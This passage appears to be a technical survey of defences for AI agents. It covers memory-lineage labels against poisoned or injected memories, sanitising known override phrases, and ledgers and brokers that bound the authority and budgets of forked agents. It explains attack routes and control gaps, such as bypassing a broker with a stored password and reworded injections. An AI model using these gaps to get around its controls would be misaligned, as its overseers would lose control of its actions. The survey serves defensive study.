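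Ouyang and Hou also tried the final check on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. They ran the cases with an ordinary agent and with one that they had deliberately set up to trust instructions in tool output:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded, permissive agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
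| None | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Refuse | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Remove and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Refusing an action prevents the harm but often leaves the user's task unfinished. Removing the untrusted text and trying again completed more of the permissive agent's tasks, but the software had to block 31 calls because the model kept repeating the bad request. With repair, it had to block only four. The trusted bill details for the repairs came from the benchmark's own answers, but a company would have to get them from its bank or accounting system. AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these cases test the check on actions, not the lineage behind it.

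The software allowed all four harmless workflows in the scripted tests. A defence modelled on withholding memories altogether also stopped the three attacks, but it blocked all four harmless workflows. In another comparison, the agent had 13 legitimate actions to perform with both trusted and untrusted memories in its prompt. Treating the whole prompt as untrusted prevented all 13. Rules for each parameter let the agent complete nine and still blocked the attacker's value in all 13.

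MemLineage adds little computing time. On a single processor core, it took a median of 0.21 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.72 milliseconds to check and label eight retrieved entries, while a call to a language model typically takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. These timings don't include estimating the weights with a model, which would require an extra call each time the agent writes a memory.

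### Who sets the weights

The agent's own software sets the weights when it writes an entry, and Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to do so. The simplest, which amounts to ClawMMU's rule, gives a weight of 1 to every memory the agent had just retrieved. This includes every retrieved memory, but a web page the agent ignored counts as much as the document it summarised. The main scripted test used this method, so the perfect score there doesn't depend on estimating influence.

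Another method asks a second language model to score how much each parent influenced the entry. Ouyang and Hou tested only a scripted stand-in for this judge, whose confidence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further summary:

| Summaries in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the last link | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| External label survives if τ = 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
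| External label survives if τ = 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| External label survives if τ = 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An operator who tested only single summaries might choose a threshold of 0.3, at which the PDF's claim would be Trusted after five summaries. The decline is assumed rather than measured, so this test can't establish which threshold would suit a real judge. The judge also has to read the untrusted text to score it, so that text could influence its own score. Ouyang and Hou take precautions against this but accept that some risk remains.

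The last method reads the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input affects the output. It works only if the operator can inspect the model's internals, and Ouyang and Hou haven't yet measured how well it performs.

The problem gets harder when memory passes between companies. MemLineage's evaluation covers only one host, with one list of trusted keys. If A's entries arrive at C with their weights and labels, the wholesaler's signature shows that nobody has changed the weights since signing, but not that the wholesaler's software estimated them well. C's operator can ignore the labels and treat all of A's notes as External, which is safer and fits Ouyang and Hou's definitions. But the haulage company then can't distinguish what A learned from the wholesaler's staff from what A read on a website.

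### When a link is missing

MemLineage can pass on distrust only along recorded links. By default, the software records the memories an agent last retrieved as parents of the next entry it writes. If A writes its note on the fee without retrieving the PDF through the memory system or declaring it as a parent, the note has no parents and gets level 0.

Ouyang and Hou tested a case of this kind, and the harmful action went ahead. It also went ahead when the link existed but its weight of 0.20 was below the threshold of 0.3. At a weight of 0.50, the software blocked the action. They first call the default of Trusted "conservative" because it doesn't invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence. They later concede that it is also the most permissive choice when the software decides whether to allow an action, which is the better description.

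An operator can choose a stricter mode that refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without parents. This mode stopped the harmful action, but it also blocked one of the four harmless workflows, in which a user had stored a direct instruction to send an email. The instruction had no parents because the user had typed it. Setting the threshold to zero for declared links fixed the case with the weak link without blocking any of the four workflows. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that neither setting can recover a parent that the software never observed.

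Research on this is still thin. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers related to agent security, 37 of them preprints, and found the literature relatively mature on attacks and benchmarks but weak on the integrity of lasting memory.

### What an adapter emitted for the model

Suppose C does pay account 4471 and the two companies argue about the cause. The manifest doesn't show which notes C's software gave the model before the payment. Ferro and Schrock (2026) propose a signed record of that step in *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery*, an individual Internet-Draft from August 2026.

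The record comes from the adapter, the software that selects memories and turns them into text for the model. The selected text, in its final order and with any labels around it, is the projection. For each request, the adapter records:

- hashes of the request, of the rules for selecting memories, and of the list of author keys that it accepted at the time
- the selected memories in order, with a hash of each one, a hash of the text made from it, and its trust label
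- how many other memories it left out for each of four reasons, such as lack of space
- the length and hash of the whole projection

The adapter then signs the record in the canonical form of RFC 8785. Anyone with the original memories, the projection and the adapter's public key can check it.

If everything matches, the holder of the adapter's key has attested that it emitted exactly this text under these rules. The record doesn't prove that the text reached the model, that the model used it, that anyone authorised the payment or that a payment took place. Ferro and Schrock's format makes some of these limits explicit. Every record must contain four fields, covering model use, the link to an action, authorisation and outcome. Each field must have the value `NOT_ESTABLISHED`, and a verifier must reject any record with a different value in one of them.

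In the dispute, the wholesaler could use the record to show that C's adapter emitted the note on the fee, but couldn't prove that the note caused the payment. If A had also sent a correction, the wholesaler could check whether the correction's hash was among the selected memories. If it wasn't, the wholesaler couldn't learn why from the record, because the adapter gives only totals for the memories it left out. Giving only totals protects the contents of C's memory from outsiders.

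The trust labels in the record are easy to misread. They come from a separate memory format described in another draft, *ApertoMemory* (Ferro, 2026). In that format, the owner keeps a list of other authors' keys that they currently accept, and "trusted" means that the author's key is on the list. If C's operator has accepted the wholesaler's key, the note on the fee is "trusted" whether or not it is accurate. Ferro and Schrock warn that a signed projection can preserve poisoned content with high integrity.

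Ferro and Schrock also report that their two projects produced identical bytes for one complete example, after their attempt exposed two places where the draft was too vague. They describe this as limited evidence for the cases they checked, which seems right, since both implementations come from the people who wrote the draft.

### The test with 200 known patterns

C's software also has to prevent the model from treating a note as a command. To do this, Ravindran's library wraps inherited memories in markers, with an instruction to treat the text between them as information only. Before wrapping the memories, it replaces any text in them that resembles a marker, a speaker label or a known phrase for overriding instructions. It also checks that each entry suits its component, so it would remove a command that appeared among the facts.

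Ravindran tested the library on 200 known attack patterns in four groups of 50. The replacement step caught 197. The check on entry types caught the other three, which used unusual characters as a disguise. Ravindran reports that the model executed none of the 200.

The 200 patterns are a fixed list of known patterns, and the replacement step works by looking for known patterns, so the result may show little more than that the library recognises the phrases it was written to recognise. No successes in 200 attempts would put the success rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence only if the patterns were a random sample of the attacks that C will face. Ravindran doesn't report testing the library on patterns that somebody else had collected without seeing the code. An attacker can also read the code and try new wordings until one gets through, which a fixed list doesn't test. All three patterns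 that the replacement step missed were among the 50 disguised ones, a 6% miss rate for that group even though nobody had tailored the disguises to the library.

The test also provides little evidence about the instruction at the top, because the software dealt with all 200 patterns before the model had to rely on that instruction. The check on entry types can't reject commands in every entry, because procedural memory consists of instructions, such as how to book the loading bay.

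A false statement can do harm without containing a command. "Lund charges an unloading fee, payable in advance to account 4471" is an ordinary sentence that matches no attack pattern. *Utility Under Attack* studies harmful memories of this sort, which pass content screening without a warning. Ravindran's library would most likely present the note to C as a fact, with A's confidence score next to it. Somebody at the haulage company would have to ask Lund to find out that it was false.

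## Authority and obligations that pass to a successor

A valid lineage record shows the supplier that the wholesaler acknowledges B as a fork of A, but not whether B may order on the wholesaler's account. That authority depends on what somebody has permitted B to do. The wholesaler could fork A purely for testing and give the copy none of A's budget, passwords or rights under its contracts. It could also give A's whole job to a product bought from another company, and that product would then have A's authority without descending from A.

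Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, write that permission to create a child agent doesn't give the child all of the parent's permissions. They focus mainly on a single agent that changes after somebody has authorised it, for example by learning a new routine or gaining a new tool. They propose that the operator set two limits when granting a permission. The ceiling is the most the agent may ever do under that permission. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the permission remains valid.

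If the wholesaler lets A update its memory but not change its model, changing the model suspends the permission, even if A's next order would be tiny. Below the ceiling, A's authority can shrink at any time and can grow if A meets conditions set in advance. A good record can't raise the ceiling, partly because A may have produced the record. Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can raise its authority above the ceiling if an outside monitor checks every protected action and judges its effects correctly. They report no experiments and leave open how to limit several related agents together.

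### Two forks and one budget

Suppose agent A may spend 100 units and the wholesaler forks it into two agents, each with the same limit. If the wholesaler checks each fork separately, both pass because neither may spend more than A could, even though together they can spend 200.

This is the opening example in Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, a preprint with a prototype. Their remedy is to divide authority among an agent's descendants instead of copying it to each one. A ledger outside the agents records who may do what and how much each may still spend. A broker, which is a program between the agents and the outside world, checks every protected action against the ledger before letting it through. The ledger enforces this rule for each original grant:

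```
spent so far + remaining budgets of all active agents ≤ original grant
```

If A has spent 25 of its 100 units when the wholesaler forks it, 75 remain to divide. The wholesaler might leave A 45 and give B 30. If B then spends 10, the total spent is 35, A has 45 left, and B has 20 left, which still adds up to 100.

Limits on things other than money can also double. If the grant allows one agent to place live orders at a time, two copies of the grant allow two. Forks can also combine permissions in a way that nobody approved. The wholesaler might let one fork read customers' bank details and another send email to outside companies, each of which is reasonable alone. Together, the forks can send bank details outside the company. Zhu and Wang's model therefore describes a permission as a complete action, including what the agent sends, to whom and for what purpose. The prototype treats each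 permission as just a label.

### Identifying who holds the authority

Zhu and Wang give authority to a generation, meaning one version of an agent during one period of authorisation. The ledger computes its identifier roughly like this:

```
manifest   = hash(code, model route, skills, memory policy, ...)
identifier = hash(population, root grant, sequence number,
                  parent, lineage, manifest)
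```

The population is the group of agents that share a spending limit, and the root grant is the original permission from the wholesaler. The ledger issues a new sequence number for every generation, so two byte-identical copies of A get different identifiers. The prototype's manifest has eight fields, including a hash of the memory policy but not of the memory itself, so B's identifier wouldn't show whether B received all of A's notes or none.

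The parent in this formula is the authorisation parent, the one earlier generation from which a successor gets its authority. A separate entry can name the source of the successor's code or data, but that entry gives no authority. If the wholesaler builds B from an old backup of A and gives B part of A's current budget, the backup is the source and the current A is the authorisation parent. If a former employee starts a copy of A at another company, A is the copy's source, but the copy has no authorisation parent and the broker refuses its requests.

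The `parent` field in an ordinary lineage record is closer to Zhu and Wang's source, because it records where an agent came from without giving it a budget.

### Replacing A in one step

When an operator upgrades an agent, there is a risk that the old and new versions both have authority for a moment, or that neither does. This could happen if the operator's software activates the new version, crashes, and only retires the old one after restarting. Zhu and Wang's protocol for replacement avoids the gap:

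1. Somebody proposes the new version, which has no authority yet.
2. A certifier approves that exact version. The ledger checks that the certifier and the proposer answer to different controlling parties.
3. The ledger reserves the part of A's remaining authority that the new version will get. In the prototype, A can't start any new protected action while the reservation lasts.
4. In a single transaction, the ledger retires A and activates the new version.

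Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving such a change. It recovered with the old version active 12 times and with the new one active four times, but never with both or neither active. The test covers one program writing to one set of files, so it doesn't show how a ledger spread over several machines would behave.

A fork follows the same principle. The ledger checks all the children together, then retires the parent and activates the children in one transaction. The children's combined budgets may not exceed what the parent had left.

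### What this means for A

A is supposed to keep running after the fork, but in this protocol the parent of a fork never stays active. The wholesaler would therefore have to register two children: B, and a new generation that continues A. Call the old generation A1 and its continuation A2:

```
A1  (25 spent, 75 left, retired at the fork)
├── A2  (45)
└── B   (30)
```

A2 can have the same code, memory and public name as A1, so the supplier may not notice any change. But the ledger records A2 and B as siblings, and neither as the original.

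To fork A, the wholesaler needs an independent approval for each of A2 and B, even though nothing about A has changed. The prototype also never lets two active generations hold the same permission label, so A2 and B couldn't both have "place orders". The wholesaler would have to define one label for head office and another for the branch. Zhu and Wang's broader model lets several agents hold the same permission if the original grant allows that many, but they haven't built this.

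The wholesaler also can't close the branch later and return B's unspent money to A2, because A2 would then have authority from two parents, and the protocol has no operation for that.

If the wholesaler does want each agent to have 100 units, it can set up a separate population for B with its own grant. The total of 200 is then a choice made by someone with the power to issue grants, rather than a result of copying a file.

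In Amazon's L3M, Eisenach and colleagues let the parent stay active and lend part of its budget to a child, which fits A's situation better. The budget counts model calls, not money. Computer-checked proofs show that a new child's permissions never exceed its parent's, and that a family of agents can't spend more than its root agent's budget. But the budget proof covers only one batch of loans, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that it needs extending to cover later loans and returns. A parent and child can also hold the same permission at once, so the runtime conserves the budget but doesn't limit how many agents may do the same thing.

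### Cutting off a line of descent

For each generation, Zhu and Wang's ledger keeps a list of the root grant and every authorisation ancestor, ending with the generation itself. If the wholesaler later replaces B with an updated version, B2, the lists are:

| Generation | Its list |
|---|---|
| A2 | root, A1, A2 |
| B | root, A1, B |
| B2 | root, A1, B, B2 |

To cut off a line, the wholesaler adds one of these entries to a permanent list of cuts. The broker then refuses any new action by a generation whose own list contains that entry. Cutting B stops B2 but not A2. Cutting A1 stops both A2 and B2, as the wholesaler would want if it found that somebody had tampered with A before the fork. Retiring A1 doesn't stop its descendants, because otherwise every fork would disable its own children.

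A cut works even if nobody finds the descendants. If B2 is running on an offline laptop, the broker refuses B2's next payment when the laptop reconnects. The cut can't reverse payments B2 has already made or remove A's notes from B2's memory.

If the wholesaler wants to put a cleaned-up version of A back to work after cutting A1, it must issue a new root grant, which Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root, rather than delete A1 from the new version's list. The population may have no active agents at that moment. The person who issues the grant must be independent of whoever proposed the new version.

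A re-root also starts a new count of spending. If A1 and its descendants had spent 90 units under the old grant, and the new grant is for 100, the total could reach 190. The population's own ceiling stays in place, but it limits only how much the active agents hold at one time. The 100-unit limit therefore applies only within a single grant, and keeping total spending down across grants depends on the judgement of the person who issues the next one.

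### Rollback doesn't refund the budget

Suppose B spends 20 units of its 30-unit budget, and an update then makes it order the wrong goods. The wholesaler restores last month's version, saved before B had spent anything. If the restored files included the budget, B would have 30 units again.

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the restored version is a new generation whose parent is the current B. Its manifest can match last month's exactly, but it gets a new sequence number and identifier, and it receives at most the 10 units B has left. It also needs a new approval, because the old one named the old identifier. In one of their tests, a generation spent 90 of 100 tokens before handing over, and the ledger limited its successor to the remaining 10.

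As in He and Yu's scheme for agent memory, a rollback doesn't undo a revocation. If the wholesaler has revoked B, restoring an earlier version as B's successor fails because B is still in its list.

### Testing the ledger

Zhu and Wang tested the prototype on 32 cases, having decided in advance that it should allow 14 and refuse 18. In 24 cases, one part of an agent, such as its code or its model, changes in a way that is harmless, reduces the agent's authority, expands that authority or weakens the controls. The other eight are a normal replacement, a re-root and six attacks, including two forks that copy one budget and an agent that approves itself.

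Zhu and Wang sent every case to the ledger in two command formats, and all 64 replays gave the expected decision. Both formats lead to the same ledger, so the second set mainly tests the translation. A separately written checker then accepted the 64 original traces and rejected all 28 altered ones. Zhu and Wang had changed a relevant fact in each altered trace and recomputed the surrounding hashes, so a simple hash check would have missed the changes. This test is more demanding than Ravindran's on memory packages, although 28 alterations chosen by the developers can't cover everything an attacker might try.

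They also compared the ledger with simplified versions of four other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept anything while the session lasts | 14 of 32 |
| Refuse any agent whose files have changed | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke along chains of delegation | 23 of 32 |
| Check each successor against a fixed ceiling | 29 of 32 |
| Zhu and Wang's ledger | 32 of 32 |

The fixed ceiling scores nearly as well as the ledger because most of the cases involve a single agent, for which a ceiling is enough. Its three errors were on the copied budget and on two cases of authority inherited from an earlier generation. Its score would fall if more cases involved forks, so the percentages mean little and the kinds of error are more useful.

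The ledger also worked in limited tests with two public systems. Zhu and Wang used Genesis to create a descendant of Enoch, restarted it and transferred authority to it. The broker then accepted an action from the descendant and refused the same action from its predecessor. They did the same with a copy of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own program, after making one prepared edit with its editing tool. They didn't run its full self-modification process, and they didn't build the broker into either system.

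### What the proofs assume

The proofs hold only if every protected action goes through the broker. If A's memory includes a password for the supplier's website, a fork can log in and order there directly. The ledger will still show 30 units left for B, no matter how many B has bought this way. To prevent this, the wholesaler would have to store such passwords only in the broker, or persuade the supplier to accept orders only from the broker.

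The proofs also assume that the broker can tell who is making a request, but the prototype doesn't authenticate callers with public-key signatures or by any other means. It checks that records match their hashes and that the named certifier appears in a fixed list. A stranger who could reach the prototype and knew B's identifier could therefore spend B's budget. Adding signatures wouldn't stop an unauthorised copy that had B's key from doing the same, but B and the copy would draw on the same 30 units, so the total budget wouldn't increase.

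The ledger tracks permissions and budgets, but not what the wholesaler owes. If A ordered pallets before the fork, the ledger counts the cost as spent but doesn't record whether A2 or B has to confirm the delivery and settle the invoice.

### Succession Receipts

*Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026, proposes a signed file that covers obligations as well as authority. The file is meant to let outsiders, such as a supplier or an auditor, check a completed transfer without access to the company's systems.

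Say the wholesaler eventually retires A and gives its work to B, while A still has an unpaid invoice from the supplier. In shortened form, with invented values, the receipt might look like this:

```
{
  "issuer": {"id": "urn:example:wholesaler-registry"},
  "credentialSubject": {
    "predecessor": {
      "steward_id": "A",
      "revoked_authorities": ["head-office-purchasing"],
      "replaced": true
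    },
    "successor": {
      "steward_id": "B",
      "authority_scope": "head-office-purchasing",
      "authority_status": "active"
    },
    "legitimacy": {"legitimacy_id": "..."},
    "obligations_carried": ["invoice-0417"],
    "commitments_carried": ["confirm-friday-pallets"]
  },
  "evidence": [ ... ],
  "proof": {"receipt_hash": "...", "signature": "..."}
}
```

Sabey uses the term "steward" for an agent that can hold authority and obligations. The issuer is the system that managed the transfer, here the wholesaler's registry. The legitimacy entry points to the evaluation under which the issuer approved the transfer. The evidence section contains copies of the events the registry recorded at the time, such as the proposal, the approval, the end of A's authority and the grant to B.

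The supplier needs the receipt and the issuer's public key, and checks them in this order:

1. It recomputes the receipt's hash and checks the issuer's signature.
2. It recomputes the hash of every event in the evidence.
3. It checks any signatures on the events. An event may be unsigned, but a wrong signature invalidates the receipt.
4. It compares the claims with the events in both directions.

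Checking in both directions catches both false claims and omissions in the summary. If A lost its purchasing authority according to the receipt, an event must record the loss. If an event records that B took over invoice 0417, the list of obligations must include that invoice, so the wholesaler can't present the event and leave the invoice out.

But the check covers only events in the file. If the registry never recorded the invoice, its absence from the list breaks no rule. The supplier could notice that its invoice was missing, but an auditor with no other records could not. Even when the invoice is there, the receipt shows only that the registry assigned the debt to B. The supplier doesn't sign anything, so the receipt doesn't show that the supplier agreed to the change.

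The listed checks also don't compare the authority B gained with the authority A lost. A receipt could accurately document that the wholesaler gave B a budget of 100 units without reducing A's. The receipt would pass the checks, and the two agents could spend 200 units between them. Sabey's format records what happened to the budget, whereas Zhu and Wang's ledger would have rejected the transaction.

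The receipt can also refer to a person's prior approval of the transfer by including an identifier for the approved action and a hash of the approval. A supplier that has the approval can confirm that it matches this exact transfer. Without it, the supplier can check only that the reference has the right form. *SD Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026) describes a way to disclose selected parts of the receipt to readers who shouldn't see all of it.

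### Two events with the same hash

Sabey acknowledges a flaw in how the format hashes events. It joins the fields of an event without marking where one ends and the next begins. The event type comes directly before the aggregate type, which says what sort of thing the event is about. With made-up names, two different events can then produce the same text:

| Event type | Aggregate type | Joined text |
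|---|---|---|
| Revoked | GrantRequest | RevokedGrantRequest |
| RevokedGrant | Request | RevokedGrantRequest |

The upper row might mean that somebody withdrew a request for authority, and the lower row that they revoked the authority itself. If all the other fields are equal, the input to SHA-256 is identical, so the two events have the same hash without anyone having to break SHA-256. The signature on an event covers only this hash, so a signature made for one event is also valid for the other.

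The issuer's signature on a finished receipt covers the original fields and their boundaries, so an outsider can't move a boundary without invalidating the signature. But someone could take a signed event out of its receipt, move the boundary, and present the event elsewhere. Someone with the key for receipts, but not the separate key for events, could also put the changed event into a new receipt.

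Sabey plans to put each field's length before it in a later version, as Saidi's MutMem does. The two inputs would become `7:Revoked12:GrantRequest` and `12:RevokedGrant7:Request`. Until then, Sabey advises verifiers to reject event types and aggregate types that aren't on the published list. No event type on that list is the beginning of another, so the list couldn't include both "Revoked" and "RevokedGrant".

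### An issuer that lies

The flaw matters less than the issuer's control over the evidence. Suppose the wholesaler, to escape a debt, falsely claims that it transferred A's work and unpaid invoices to B last month, just before it sold B to a company with no money. It can invent the events, compute their hashes, sign them, write matching claims and sign the receipt, and every check will pass. Sabey acknowledges that a receipt proves what the issuer recorded, not that the issuer is honest.

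Sabey therefore advises verifiers to compare the receipt with hashes of the registry's record kept in something like a transparency log. This comparison would expose a transfer that the wholesaler invented afterwards, but not a false event that it entered at the time. The current version of the receipt gives the position of its last event in the registry's record, so the supplier knows how far to check.

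As with a lineage record, the supplier must also get the public key through a separate channel that it trusts.

### Whom the supplier has to trust

| Proposal | What it can establish | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang | An agent stays below a fixed ceiling as it changes | The monitor, and its judgement of what each action does |
| Eisenach and colleagues | A new child has no wider permissions than its parent | L3M's core code and records, and the person who wrote the original grant |
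| Zhu and Wang | All active descendants together stay within one grant | The ledger, the broker and the independent approvers |
| Sabey | The issuer signed a consistent account of a completed transfer | The issuer, and the source of its public key |

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to Zhang and Zhang. It lets an agent learn freely, but only a change signed by the operator can widen the agent's authority.

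Apart from Sabey's receipts, these designs mainly help the operator control its own agents. If the wholesaler runs Zhu and Wang's ledger and broker, the supplier can't see them and gets no proof that B stayed within its budget. Even if the wholesaler let the supplier query the ledger, the supplier would have to trust the wholesaler's answers unless someone else ran the ledger.

A Succession Receipt is easier to pass on, but it records only one moment. If the wholesaler transfers A's authority to B on Friday and withdraws it on Monday, Friday's receipt still verifies on Tuesday. The supplier would also have to check that B's authority is still in force before accepting a large order from B.

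## Recall rights and how they are attached

The wholesaler can withdraw B's authority on Monday because it runs the registry that granted that authority. It doesn't control the delivery notes it sent to C, which are on the haulage company's servers. To get them back, or at least stop C from using them, it needs a recall right, which is attached to a fork or a memory handover and allows its holder to withdraw what one agent passed to another or to stop its use.

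To avoid arguing later, the two companies have to settle five things in advance. The table also shows what the wholesaler might decide for B:

| Part | Question | A's notes to C | The fork B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Who may recall? | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |
| Scope | What does the recall cover? | The deliveries section and anything C derived from it | B's authority and its copy of A's memory |
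| Trigger | When may the holder act? | On 1 March 2027, when the contract ends, or if a note proves false | When the branch closes, or if somebody steals B's key |
| Duty | What must happen then? | C stops using the notes, and its operator later deletes them | B stops, and another agent takes over its open orders |
| Reach | Which later successors does it affect? | Subcontractors that got the notes from C | B2 and any forks of B |

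The haulage company can't make promises for its subcontractors. It can only promise to attach the same terms when it passes the notes on, and to forward any recall.

### Read permission, erasure and product recall

A recall right lets the wholesaler end C's use of a note. Ravindran uses "recall" differently, to mean an agent's retrieval of stored memories, which requires a read permission. If the wholesaler gives C the notes for good, C has permission to use them, but nobody has a recall right.

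Under European data protection law, the right to erasure belongs to the person the data describes. If a delivery note contains a driver's mobile number, the driver may be able to demand its deletion even if the two companies never agreed on a recall. The wholesaler can recall notes that contain no personal data. Ravindran claims that redacting an entry satisfies erasure requirements, but this seems doubtful because authorised parties can restore the redacted details. Reversible redaction would suit a recall better, since the wholesaler might recall a note by mistake.

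In the EU AI Act, recall applies to a whole AI system. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as a measure aimed at a system's "return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use". The provider is roughly the company that supplies the system, and recall applies once other organisations have received it. A later amendment changed some nearby definitions, but the updated text of *Article 3* keeps this one. A's notes aren't an AI system, so taking them back is not a recall in this sense. Disabling B could be, if the wholesaler had supplied B to another company.

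### A recall clause in the manifest

The wholesaler can add its terms to the manifest from September, shown here in shortened form:

```
{
  "source": "did:web:wholesaler.example:agents:a",
  "recipient": "did:web:haulier.example:agents:c",
  "created": "2026-09-01T09:00:00Z",
  "sections": {"deliveries": "5e0c...", ... },
  "recall": {
    "holder": "did:web:wholesaler.example",
    "covers": ["deliveries"],
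    "includeDerived": true,
    "triggers": ["expiry", "contract-ended", "note-false"],
    "expires": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z",
    "stopUseWithinHours": 24,
    "deleteAfterDays": 30,
    "attachWhenSharing": true,
    "notices": "did:web:wholesaler.example#recalls"
  },
  "signature": "..."
}
```

The signature now also covers the `recall` clause, so it no longer verifies if somebody removes or edits that clause. In Portable Agent Memory, somebody could delete a clause outside `components` unnoticed. Undetected deletion matters more for a recall clause than for a permission, because a recipient that deletes a permission can usually do less, while one that deletes a recall clause removes an obligation.

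The wholesaler's signature shows only that the wholesaler wants these terms. The haulage company should show that it accepts them by signing a hash of the manifest before the wholesaler sends the notes, because it has little reason to sign afterwards.

If C gives the notes to a subcontractor along with the manifest, the subcontractor sees the clause when it checks where the notes came from. But C can also paste the text into an email, and the subcontractor then gets neither the clause nor any proof of origin.

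C can ignore the clause just as easily, because it is text in a file and has no effect unless the haulage company's software reads and enforces it. On 2 March the notes will still be on C's disk and the signature will still verify. If the wholesaler finds out that C is still using the notes, it can prove what the haulage company agreed to.

### Expiry dates and capability tokens

The simplest way to support the clause is a permission that expires. C's software checks the expiry date and stops using the notes after that date, even if it can't contact the wholesaler. IETF's *AAE* (2026), an Internet-Draft on authorising agents, lists this kind of offline check among its requirements.

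*Agent Passport System (APS)*, an individual Internet-Draft (Pidlisnyi, 2026), requires each permission to state a fixed expiry time instead of a duration. Suppose C may use the notes for 90 days from 1 September, until 30 November, and shares them with a subcontractor on the same terms on 29 November. If the terms are "90 days", the subcontractor can use the notes until 27 February, but if they are "until 30 November", it has one day.

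An expiry date doesn't help if the wholesaler needs the notes back before then. The haulage company also runs the software that checks the date, so it can remove the check or set the clock back.

A capability token is a signed permission for a named recipient. With the fields from Ravindran's format, a token for C might look like this:

```
{
  "id": "cap:...",
  "scope_expression": {"type": "component", "components": ["semantic"]},
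  "permissions": ["read", "derive"],
  "issuer": "operator:wholesaler",
  "issuer_signature": "ed25519:...",
  "audience": "agent:c",
  "expires_at": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z"
}
```

C may read the facts in the package and derive new ones from them, but it may not pass them on because the token doesn't include the `export` permission. The format's other permissions are `write`, `redact` and `rehydrate` (loading memories into an agent). The issuer can also limit a token to listed entries or entries with certain tags.

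The wholesaler would revoke the token to recall the facts early. In a test, Ravindran's library rejected all 50 revoked tokens, along with 100 expired ones, 100 for the wrong recipient and 100 with invalid signatures. But the token has no field that points to a revocation list, and Ravindran doesn't explain how C's software would learn of a revocation. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), another draft, relies on a store that tracks each capability's ancestors and descendants, and acknowledges that everyone has to trust the store.

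Even if the library always had current revocation data, the haulage company could bypass the library. The package isn't encrypted, so anybody with the file can open it in a text editor. C may also have copied the facts into its own memory, where nothing checks the token.

### Revocation lists and stale copies

With a revocation list, C's software checks before each use whether the wholesaler has recalled the notes. Suppose C plans a delivery at 8:00, the wholesaler recalls the notes at 8:05, and C books the lorry at 8:10. A check during planning would miss the recall, so Pidlisnyi requires a second check when the agent acts. In the draft's two-phase design, each approval also expires and works only once.

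C's software may be unable to reach the wholesaler's list when C needs it. If it then stops, a network fault or an attacker can keep the lorries in the yard. It can instead use its last copy of the list, but that copy may be out of date. If it refreshes the copy once a day, a recall can take a day to take effect.

The recall may never reach agents that C has created. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, built working attacks on a standard installation of OpenClaw and identified four kinds of weakness in how agents create helpers. One is that changes to a parent's memory may not reach a child that already exists. C could therefore drop the notes while a helper it started earlier keeps using them. Cai and colleagues confirmed their findings with models from five more vendors, which suggests that the fault is in the framework rather than any one model. They propose a synchronisation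 protocol based on memory revisions.

### A key held by a third party

The wholesaler could instead encrypt the notes and give the key to a third party, such as an escrow company. C sends the third party an encrypted note whenever it needs to read one. After a recall, the third party stops decrypting them. This is stronger than a token or a list, because the haulage company can't open a note by changing its own software.

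The escrow company has to keep the key to itself, because with the key C can open everything without asking again. Even if the company decrypts one note at a time, C can keep every note it has opened, and an operator who expects a recall could have C request all of them on the first day. A daily limit would slow this down and might give the wholesaler some warning.

The arrangement also makes both sides depend on the escrow company. C loses access to the notes if it goes bankrupt, and the wholesaler loses control of them if its staff help the haulage company.

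### A shared log of withdrawn sections

The wholesaler may not know who has the notes by the time it recalls them. It can publish a signed notice with the section's hash in a transparency log, where any subcontractor with the manifest can look it up.

Pidlisnyi specifies that such a notice should identify the revoked permission and record when it was revoked, on whose authority and why. When a revocation spreads to descendants, each of their notices refers back to the original one. The system signs a completion record after saving the last notice. Until that record appears, outsiders must assume that the revocation is still in progress.

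A subcontractor that received the notes by email can't use the log because, without the manifest, it doesn't know which hash to look for. It can't compute the hash from the text either, since it lacks the salt and may have a reworded version. Somebody also has to read the log and act on it. A completion record covers only the permissions recorded in the system, not copies or summaries of the notes.

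### Retiring a family of agents in L3M

The methods so far depend on each recipient. In Amazon's L3M, one command can stop an agent and everything below it. Eisenach and colleagues give each agent a grant, a list of what it may do, and store it where the agent can't change it. The runtime keeps a child's permissions within its parent's by refusing any request for a wider grant instead of trimming it.

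When the wholesaler retires an agent, L3M removes the working directories and grants of that agent and all its descendants, starting with the deepest. Any budget a parent lent to a retired child goes back to the parent.

L3M uses agents' names to determine which agents descend from which. If agent A is named `wholesaler/a` and agent B is named `wholesaler/a/b`, B is a descendant of A, and retiring A also retires B. If the wholesaler wants B to outlive A, it has to give B a name outside A's part of the tree when it creates B, because L3M doesn't let an agent change parents later.

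The logs survive, so B's log still contains the transcript it inherited from A. A later clean-up step deletes B's inbox and its copy of the persona files but keeps the log. The surviving log is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't help a wholesaler that wants its notes back.

Retirement also has no effect outside the system. If the haulage company uses L3M as well, C runs in a separate repository with its own administrators. A can send C a letter containing the notes, but once the letter arrives, the wholesaler can't access C's inbox to remove it. Eisenach and colleagues make the same point about secrets: an agent that can read a key can copy it into a file and publish the file, and L3M can't get the key back.

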